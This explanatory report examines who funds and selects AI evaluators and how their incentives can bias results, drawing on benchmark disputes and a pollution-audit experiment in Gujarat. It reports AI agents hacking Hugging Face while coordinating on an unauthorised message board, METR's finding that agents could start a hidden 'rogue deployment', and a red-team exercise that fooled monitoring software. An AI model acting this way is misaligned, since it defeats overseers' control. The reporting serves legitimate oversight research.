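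Epoch AI then published the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, but Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them to check whether a model did worse on those. When Epoch AI added a harder tier in July 2025, it kept 20 problems from OpenAI. It had also tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. The gap between that score and the earlier 25% doesn't prove cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its version more computing power, and the two organisations used different selections of problems.

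The case shows that Epoch AI had a conflict of interest and kept quiet about it. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias an evaluator, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to. Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", since nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and its money produced a test that other developers and researchers went on to use. But until Epoch AI ran its own tests, readers had to trust OpenAI's figure. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it may have had an advantage, because it could study which kinds of problem its models got wrong before its rivals had seen the problems.

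### Benchmarks from companies that sell data

A company that sells training data can benefit from publishing a test that current models fail, because developers may want to buy data that would help them pass. This may have been one motive for Scale AI, a large data seller, to build *Humanity's Last Exam* with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The exam has 2,500 questions by experts in many subjects. According to the paper that introduced it, high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance" on questions with definite answers.

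Some of the exam's official answers were wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, the nonprofit that built LAB-Bench, reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. The organisers later arranged their own review, which put the figure at about 18% for these subjects and health. FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers chose questions. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had got wrong, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. Reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

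These errors mattered, but they don't show that Scale AI's sales influenced the exam. A charity helped run it, and a charity working alone could have made the same errors. Better evidence of commercial distortion would be a data seller choosing subjects in which it had data to sell, or giving paying customers early access to the questions.

### Certification and insurance

Other companies sell certificates. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that raised $15 million in 2025, wrote AIUC-1, which it calls a standard for AI agents, though no recognised standards body issued it. AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. Auditors examine a company's precautions, and testers try to make its agent misbehave. A company that passes receives a certificate to show its customers and can buy insurance against the agent's failures.

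The insurance should give the certifier a reason to be strict, since an insurer that covers an unreliable agent has to pay for the damage. An ordinary testing firm that passes a bad product may lose nothing until somebody finds out. But an insurer pays only when someone makes a valid claim. A client whose files are leaked by an agent will probably complain, but a policyholder whose appeal is wrongly rejected by one may never learn of the mistake, in which case her loss will not affect the price of the cover. The company that wants the certificate also pays for it, which gives the certifier a reason to keep the requirements easy enough to meet.

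AIUC-1 is too new to show which incentive is stronger. The best evidence would come from comparing failures among certified agents with those among similar uncertified ones, including failures that never led to an insurance claim.

### A developer proposes its own rules

OpenAI writes tests and now also proposes rules for the people who test it. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, recommends ways to design evaluations, and the company hopes it will influence "emerging standards". In September, OpenAI promised to develop standards with other leading developers, "with or without government support".

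Later that month the company set out what it wanted outside assessors to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work. One area is the safety case, a structured argument that a company adequately manages an activity's risks. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards a model for deception. Another area is safeguards, where assessors would try to get around a model's restrictions and test whether the safeguards stop it from giving dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. Developers would have time to fix problems before assessors published, and could ask for redactions.

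These are demanding questions, and some require information that outsiders could not get without the company's help. OpenAI also says that assessors should be able to identify risks it has missed. But the company writes the safety case, so it decides which risks and assumptions the argument covers. An assessor who spends all their time checking that argument may never reach a risk that the company left out. Delaying publication so that the company can fix a problem is reasonable when publishing at once would help attackers. Redactions are more worrying, because readers cannot judge whether a missing passage was dangerous or just embarrassing. By November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* had named the first evaluators to work inside the company and included rules on disclosing conflicts of interest.

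A separate proposal, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (21 September 2026), calls for the United States to lead work on shared international standards. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) lists three subjects: how much AI research AI systems carry out themselves, when a human must review that work, and how companies should classify and report incidents. The work would run through a US government centre and national industry bodies. Governments would decide whether to put the results into law, and OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses".

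Some of this could work against OpenAI's own interests. Common severity levels for incidents, for example, would make it easier to see which company had the most serious failures. OpenAI also says the standards should not favour particular companies or business models. But it wants to consult developers, independent experts and academics, and Constantin's account mentions no role for consumers or workers. The three subjects are ones that AI developers already discuss among themselves, and a group of patients or insurance customers would probably have chosen others.

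OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as self-regulatory, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says its model is FINRA, which oversees American brokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, but most firms that deal with the public have to join, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and can change its rules. A voluntary body of AI developers would lack both safeguards unless governments supplied them.

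Other proposals give developers less say over what is assessed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for third parties to use confidential information to verify developers' claims and also to judge their systems and practices against outside standards. An auditor could therefore fault a company for something it left out of its safety case. The paper sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

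OpenAI's proposals are evidence that industry is involved and has a conflict of interest, but not yet that results have been distorted. The proposals could still become hard to replace before anyone has tried an alternative. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, offers more ideas as a starting point for shared safety standards. Writing the first draft gives a company an advantage, even if everyone else is free to amend it.

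### Subjects that benchmarks neglect

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, reviewed about 100 critical publications from 2014 to 2024. It reports that many benchmarks began in industry and concentrate on tasks with high potential economic reward. Companies use the scores to attract customers and investors. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and tests that need a lot of data and computing favour the companies that have both.

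The review found that benchmarks for privacy, copyright and interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) were inadequate. It found almost none for corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it). Safety tests dealt almost entirely with English. One study in the review compared existing medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI. Most of the benchmarks did not match the clinicians' needs, and none covered the tasks they wanted most urgently.

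It is harder to say how much of this is due to commerce. Researchers at a handful of elite institutions introduced many of the dominant datasets, and academic journals and conferences also reward high scores. Poor measurement is common throughout the field, regardless of who funds the work. Branford and Kraft cite a survey of 445 language model benchmarks in which more than half had a disputed definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. Eriksson and colleagues built their collection by starting from well-known critical papers and following the citations, which is a good way to find problems but cannot show how common they are, or whether company tests have more of them than university tests.

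Eriksson and colleagues also cite research suggesting that effective altruism and longtermism, two movements with wealthy supporters, increasingly influence AI safety benchmarks. A field that depended on donors might therefore neglect different subjects than one that depended on companies. A donor concerned only with catastrophic risk, for instance, would not be interested in the clinicians' missing benchmarks.

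### What companies do well

Commercial evaluators have advantages in speed and scale. METR is too small to test every important model, whereas Arena had ranked 243 models by April 2025. Arena's results are shallower, but a business choosing between two new models this week may find them more useful than a careful report next month. Singh and colleagues, who are critics of Arena, say in slides about their study that large-scale testing by users, "done right", can provide a valuable signal.

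Companies also see what people use AI for, and can pay professionals to judge the results. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to build HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and released it in 2025 for other developers and researchers to use for free. The test does not fill every gap that the clinicians identified, but OpenAI chose to supply it as a public good.

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, is an even better example of a company's test that did not simply favor the company's own models. It uses work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents and engineering plans. Experienced professionals compare an AI system's version with a human's without knowing which is which. OpenAI published the first results even though Claude Opus 4.1, made by its rival Anthropic, came top.

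OpenAI nevertheless chose which work GDPval would cover. It began with the industries that contribute most to American economic output, then picked the occupations within them that earn the most in total wages and are done mainly on a computer. Those criteria make sense for a company that wants to know where businesses might pay for AI, but they exclude unpaid work, such as caring for an elderly parent with AI's help.

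## Which donors fund AI evaluation, and how much do they give?

Donors could pay for the tests that companies leave out, but it is hard to add up what they spend on evaluation, because many evaluators receive general support and also do other research, and the largest philanthropic programmes cover all kinds of AI. Two sets of commitments from 2024 that were clearly for evaluation total about $57 million. A coalition of American foundations with much wider aims has pledged nearly nine times as much.

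### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a count from October 2024, found that the funder had made $28 million in grants for technical AI safety that year, with 68%, or about $19 million, going to evaluations and benchmarks. The analysis sorted most grants by name alone, so the percentage is approximate.

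Most of the evaluation money came from the call for benchmarks that had produced LAB-Bench and Cybench. One reader of *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* complained that the foundation was spending too little overall and concentrating too much on evaluation. But one year is a poor guide to the foundation's priorities, because a single call can dominate the year's figures. In 2025 it opened a $40 million call for technical safety research. According to Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, the call covered 21 research areas, so evaluation had to compete with the others for funding.

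Individual grants range from funding for evaluation alone to support for a whole organisation. Under the earlier call, Princeton University received $863,143 for a project led by Professor Arvind Narayanan to benchmark AI systems' ability to do AI research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. By contrast, Palisade Research, which studies AI's capacity for hacking, deception and persuasion, received $2.1 million that it could spend on any of its work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*.

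A much bigger grant went to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* puts it at $28.7 million over three years from September 2025. That is more than all the evaluation grants in the 2024 count combined, but it pays for a larger research team, a fellowship programme and a governance team, so only part of it should be counted as evaluation funding.

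The same difficulty arises with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 (over 18 months), and $5.3 million in 2023, all for general support. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which is more than the three earlier grants combined.

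Redwood mostly does research, but its staff also do evaluation. In summer 2026, its chief scientist and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. A grant for a particular benchmark would not normally cover an investigation like this. General support probably makes it easier to send staff at short notice, but harder to count what a donor spends on evaluation.

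### METR and other evaluators

The other large commitment of 2024 came through the Audacious Project, which raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research organisation RAND to develop and run tests for dangerous AI capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR's work.

METR also lists support from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, from individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and from the UK AI Security Institute. Other money comes through pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. METR does not list Coefficient Giving as a supporter. Having many donors makes an evaluator less vulnerable to losing any one of them, but METR's list gives no amounts, so two or three donors could be supplying most of the money. The list also omits the value of the free computing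 credit that METR gets from AI companies.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) tells donors what their money paid for between March and June 2026. METR's staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. They concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

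As part of this work, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also been reading the researcher's notes, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Few commercial customers would have a reason to buy such a study, because it doesn't compare products and mainly benefits people outside the companies.

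METR also worked with Epoch AI on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Epoch AI has received general support from Open Philanthropy, and OpenAI paid it for FrontierMath.

Some philanthropists have funded evaluation jointly with AI companies. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund together with the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. They initially committed more than $10 million, partly for new ways to test models for dangerous capabilities. This initial sum was less than METR alone was due to receive through the Audacious Project a year later.

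### Checking AI-produced mathematics

A newer effort pays people to judge what AI systems produce, rather than the systems themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a catalogue of 722 mathematical manuscripts from an AI project. The next day it withdrew three because a sign mistake had undermined an argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. Some of the remaining manuscripts have no version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof, so mathematicians have to look for errors themselves.

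On 15 October, the Simons Foundation, a longstanding funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to support mathematicians reviewing AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* reports that the total includes both money and other resources. OpenAI is contributing $5 million, and the announcements give no breakdown of the other $10 million between Anthropic and the foundation. The two companies will also give researchers the foundation supports access to AI tools and computing power.

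The Simons Foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities to help mathematicians assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. If the whole $15 million went to reviewing the 719 manuscripts left in OpenAI's catalogue, each would get about $21,000. But the money has to cover much more than that, and AI can produce new manuscripts faster than people can read them. Agreed rules for reviewing may therefore be more useful than the individual reviews. The foundation has funded shared tools before, including some of Lean's development.

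### Larger programmes for AI in general

Much larger sums go to making AI useful or steering its effects on society. Humanity AI (2026) describes itself as a five-year initiative to make AI serve the public good. Its ten founding partners include the Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. In September 2026 it invited American nonprofits to apply for $10 million in grants for community-led projects on education, work, and the arts and humanities. The call does not list evaluation as a purpose, but it covers efforts to "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities", which could include testing it.

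Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, looked at three recent funding commitments, by Humanity AI, Current AI and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. They found that the grants so far had gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, literacy and community engagement. To their knowledge, none of the three requires independent evaluation of a working AI system as a condition of funding.

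Other programmes are closer to evaluation but not devoted to it. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invites work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and lists independent evaluation as one role they could play. Coefficient Giving has a call on AI's effects on health and wellbeing, which Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) says is not for building new AI tools. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a grant to the Alignment Project for research on reducing risks from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

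| Programme | Year | Sum | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | 2025 | $500m over five years | AI and society in the US | Humanity AI |
| Current AI | 2025 | $400m at launch, with a target of $2.5bn | Public-interest AI | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | 2026 | $200m in grants, usage credits and technical support | Health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |
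| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 2024 | $73.5m to 144 organisations | "AI for humanity" | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |
| Coefficient Giving's health and wellbeing call | 2026 | $10m to $30m | Research, policy and other work on AI's effects | Arizona State University |
| Astralis and Macroscopic Ventures | 2026 | About $10m | The role of other countries in AI safety | Astralis Foundation |
| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | 2026 | $7.5m | Alignment research | OpenAI |

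The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, could change these proportions. AI Resilience, one of its three main programmes, supports "practical technical solutions" for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. In October 2025 the foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and AI resilience between them. If it spent 0.1% of that, or $25 million, on evaluation, it would exceed Open Philanthropy's total for evaluation in the 2024 count. Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began, joined the foundation's board in September 2026.

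More money may come from the founders of Anthropic. The company has now listed its shares (Chen, 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity.

### Commercial spending

Companies rarely separate evaluation from other development costs, so comparisons with philanthropy rely on partial figures. Arena's $150 million funding round in January 2026 was about eight times as large as Open Philanthropy's evaluation grants in the 2024 count. This comparison somewhat overstates commercial spending on evaluation, because investors' money also pays for sales and expansion and may last for years.

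A British government study cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard gives a wider measure. In 2024 it found 524 firms in the United Kingdom selling AI assurance, meaning services and tools for checking that AI systems are trustworthy, but only 84 specialised in it. Together the firms employed over 12,500 people in this work and added about £1 billion to the economy, excluding what they bought from other businesses. Most of this activity probably has little to do with frontier AI, since ordinary businesses also need their hiring software or customer data checked.

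Estimates of the assurance market depend heavily on what they include. A separate industry study put the world market at $1.63 billion in 2023 and forecast $276 billion by 2030. The two studies evidently use different definitions of assurance, because otherwise Britain's £1 billion, roughly $1.3 billion, would be most of the world market. It is safe to conclude that commercial assurance is many times larger than donor-funded evaluation, but not to give a precise ratio.

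Governments do not necessarily spend more than donors. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new national AI safety institutes at $10 million. Brazil's national AI plan, worth about $4.25 billion up to 2028, gives less than 0.5% to oversight and governance, or at most about $21 million.

### Auditing in the Global South

In a July 2026 paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funders spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development. They write that about a dozen institutions provide most of this money and that, to their knowledge, none makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. They argue that the gap between AI use and AI evaluation is widest in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia.

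The paper gives no source or calculation for the range and does not list the dozen institutions, so readers cannot tell whether the range includes loans, equipment or donated computing credit. The range is best treated as an informed guess.

The claim about conditions is better supported. Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that the World Bank's rules on environmental and social risk never mention AI. An earlier study by Galdon Clavell found that fewer than a third of the European Union's AI-related research calls referred to trustworthiness, privacy, or ethics and responsibility. Large philanthropic programmes ask applicants to show awareness of responsible AI, but not to test what they build. This is decent evidence that such conditions are rare. It does not support the paper's further statement that no AI system backed by a major funder in these regions has one, because Galdon Clavell and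 Magaard do not describe checking each funder's grant agreements.

They also counted fewer than 20 independent audits of working AI systems across these regions in ten years. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector. The paper discusses eight audits individually. Three tested commercial face or speech recognition services in India, and the authors' own organisation, Eticas, carried out two others, which the clients never released. Their strict definition excludes 13 lighter assessments that Eticas carried out with the German development agency GIZ, and more than a dozen by a Chilean university. A looser definition would give a higher count, but it would still be small compared with the number of systems in use.

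One of the unreleased audits was of a model that a Latin American government was using to identify children at risk, with data on 3.9 million of them. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking, meaning that, given a random child whom the authorities had separated from their family and a random child whom they had not, it would rate the first as the higher risk 94% of the time. But the system raised alerts only for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and at that threshold it missed about a quarter of those who were separated.

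Of every 1,000 children, about 3 were separated from home, and the system would flag roughly 50 and catch about 2 of those 3. It was also scoring 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of the training data. Separation was a substitute for what the government wanted to know, because many children suffer serious harm without the authorities removing them from home. The institution that had paid for the system prompted the audit, which Eticas delivered in March 2020. The commissioning institutions did not publish it, so nobody outside can tell whether they fixed anything.

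Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require evaluation, pay for it within the project's budget and commit to publication before anyone knows the results. If the funding range is roughly right, setting aside 5% would provide $17.5 million to $30 million a year, about as much as Open Philanthropy's evaluation grants in the 2024 count. The authors disclose that Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits and that Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors, so they have an interest in this proposal. That is a good reason to seek a second estimate of the money, but not to dismiss the faults they found in the child-welfare model.

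They raise a related concern that the partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation could leave many health and education services dependent on a single company's model, with that company also supplying the benchmarks and the subsidised access. They suggest that the partners fund independent evaluation and tests that work with any developer's model.

### Subjects, regions and recipients

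The grants most clearly labelled as evaluation favour dangerous capabilities, loss of control and AI's ability to do research. There is a reasonable case for this focus, since protection from catastrophe benefits people everywhere, including in countries that receive few grants. Another argument is that whoever pays to install systems that decide on welfare or medical care could also pay to evaluate them, but those funders seldom do.

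AI developers and donors both give little attention to hunger. Aspen Digital found that only 3.6% of the 13,592 AI projects in a database linked to the United Nations' development goals concerned hunger, although it was the public's highest priority in a survey across 28 countries. The Siegel Family Endowment gave money towards Aspen Digital's planned hunger benchmarks, but Aspen Digital does not state how much.

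The imbalance is also geographic. METR, Redwood, FAR.AI, Palisade and Princeton are all American, and Humanity AI funds work in the United States. Coefficient Giving's health and wellbeing call emphasizes poorer countries, but its funding also covers policy and other research. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that a system can pass every test available to an auditor and still fail people whose language or dialect those tests do not cover.

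Donors also tend to back organisations with specialist staff and pay less attention to the shared software those organisations use. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used free program for running benchmarks, had an annual budget of under $3 million in early 2025. Its funders included Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network and two AI companies. Its head, Stella Biderman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. She declined, but foundations still ask her how they can be sure she "won't pull an OpenAI".

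## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Foundations that ask whether EleutherAI will remain a charity want to know whom it will need to please in future, and the same question applies to every evaluator. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026. Under the accord, each company will work with an "independent external auditor". According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have since agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December, but they have set no date for finishing the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, so it can choose who judges it and whether to keep them.

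### The next contract

An AI developer's power to choose its evaluator and withhold the next contract may threaten the evaluator's independence more than the fact that the developer pays. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, publishing it would cost the evaluator $2 million in expected profit. If an outside body instead assigned evaluators and fixed their fees, the developer could still pay the whole bill, but the evaluator would no longer gain by pleasing it.

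A charitable grant does not make an evaluator independent if the developer controls something else the evaluator needs, such as access to unreleased models. The developer can give that access to a friendlier evaluator next time. Losing access is less of a threat to an evaluator with other work to do. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a writer from Redwood Research says that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

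In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was auditing the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

Credit ratings provide broader evidence of this than a single scandal can. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

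After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt that rule, and companies went on hiring their own auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

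The best evidence on what happens when companies no longer choose their own evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

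Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, and the average price that plants reported was about 24,000. Auditors and plants said that an audit could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300).

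Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
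- A central pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

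Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system and found its audits unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The researchers found only 19% of the plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

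The new system cut such false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5%. In the particle data, though, auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

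The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

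The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened the plant with closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

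The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure what each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the money and invent the readings. If somebody checked their work but plants still hired them, a reputation for leniency would continue to win them business.

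In the experiment, money raised for the study funded the central pool. When Gujarat extended the reform across the state in 2015, plants again had to pay for their audits, at a fixed cost, while software assigned the auditors at random. The experiment did not test random assignment with plants paying, so its results may not fully apply to the statewide system. 3ie (2019), which had helped to fund the study, reports that the board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, three years before it took effect.

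India's national audit rules of 2025 adopt part of the idea. They assign auditors at random and forbid financial ties with the projects they audit, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid, and leave payment to later guidelines.

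### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that wants another contract has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Outside assignment and a fixed fee would weaken that reason whatever the evaluator was measuring. Back-checks could help too, but they would have to be more frequent because an AI evaluator produces fewer reports. If each visit or report has a 20% chance of being back-checked, an auditor who falsifies the results of ten visits has an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while an evaluator who falsifies three large reports on AI models has only a 49% chance. A funder might need to check most of the evaluator's reports.

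A back-check also needs something close to a true value to compare results against. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two honest teams testing the same AI model may not. Their results depend partly on how well each team draws out the model's abilities, and poor technique can lead to serious misjudgements, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. A second team can rerun a benchmark and catch invented scores, but paying evaluators a bonus for matching that team's opinion about danger would mainly encourage them to agree with one another.

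Random assignment is also harder because few organisations can test a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. An AI evaluator may also spend weeks learning how a company's systems work, and changing evaluators every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex settings like this. A single non-renewable term of perhaps three years would let an evaluator learn the systems without having a next contract to protect.

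The largest difference is what happens after a bad report. Plants in Gujarat cleaned up because a regulator could shut them down, whereas Trump described the AI accord as only "morally binding". Even though Gujarat could also close a plant for failing to submit an audit, about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year, with little difference between the two systems. Better incentives for evaluators do not help if a developer can avoid evaluation, or can ignore the results without losing customers, insurance or permission to operate.

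### Five ways to arrange the money

The table compares hiring by the developer with four alternatives that people have proposed or already use.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who sees the results | Who can end the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | The developer |
| Donor grants | Foundations and individuals | Donors choose whom to fund, but developers choose whom to let in | Often the public, apart from redactions | Each donor |
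| Pooled fund | Developers, possibly with donors | The fund | Depends on standards not yet written | Developers, if contributions are voluntary |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Depends on the law that creates it | Developers, by opting out, or Congress |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | The government or the institute | The government, and the public if it publishes | The government or legislature |

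Letting the developer hire the auditor is quick, and an auditor with a reputation to protect has some reason to be careful. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with only a few auditors, but note that it has not kept American financial reporting reliable without public oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is a good one, even though her company sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules about who can do the work.

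### Donor grants

A donor can pay for a report that no developer would commission, such as METR's study of whether AI agents could escape a company's monitoring. A harsh finding costs the donor no money unless the donor's wealth depends on AI. A grant pays for the evaluator's work, but the developer still decides whether outsiders may examine its unreleased models.

Grants are also unpredictable. A foundation may change its strategy, lose money on its investments or decide it has funded a subject for long enough. An evaluator with a three-year grant has to start looking for its next grant in the second year, and it cannot offer its staff much job security.

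Its tests suffer too, because they need constant renewal. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat a benchmark as an instrument that wears out. In their model, an AI system's score is its true quality plus a systematic bias and some random noise. The variance of the noise is:

σ² / B²

Here σ² is the basic amount of noise and B is the benchmark's validity, or how well its questions separate the best systems. B falls as those systems master the easier questions or as the answers appear in their training data. If B halves, the variance of the noise quadruples. Only questions near the limit of what the best systems can do will restore B, and few experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, and conclude that the work needs sustained public or similar funding.

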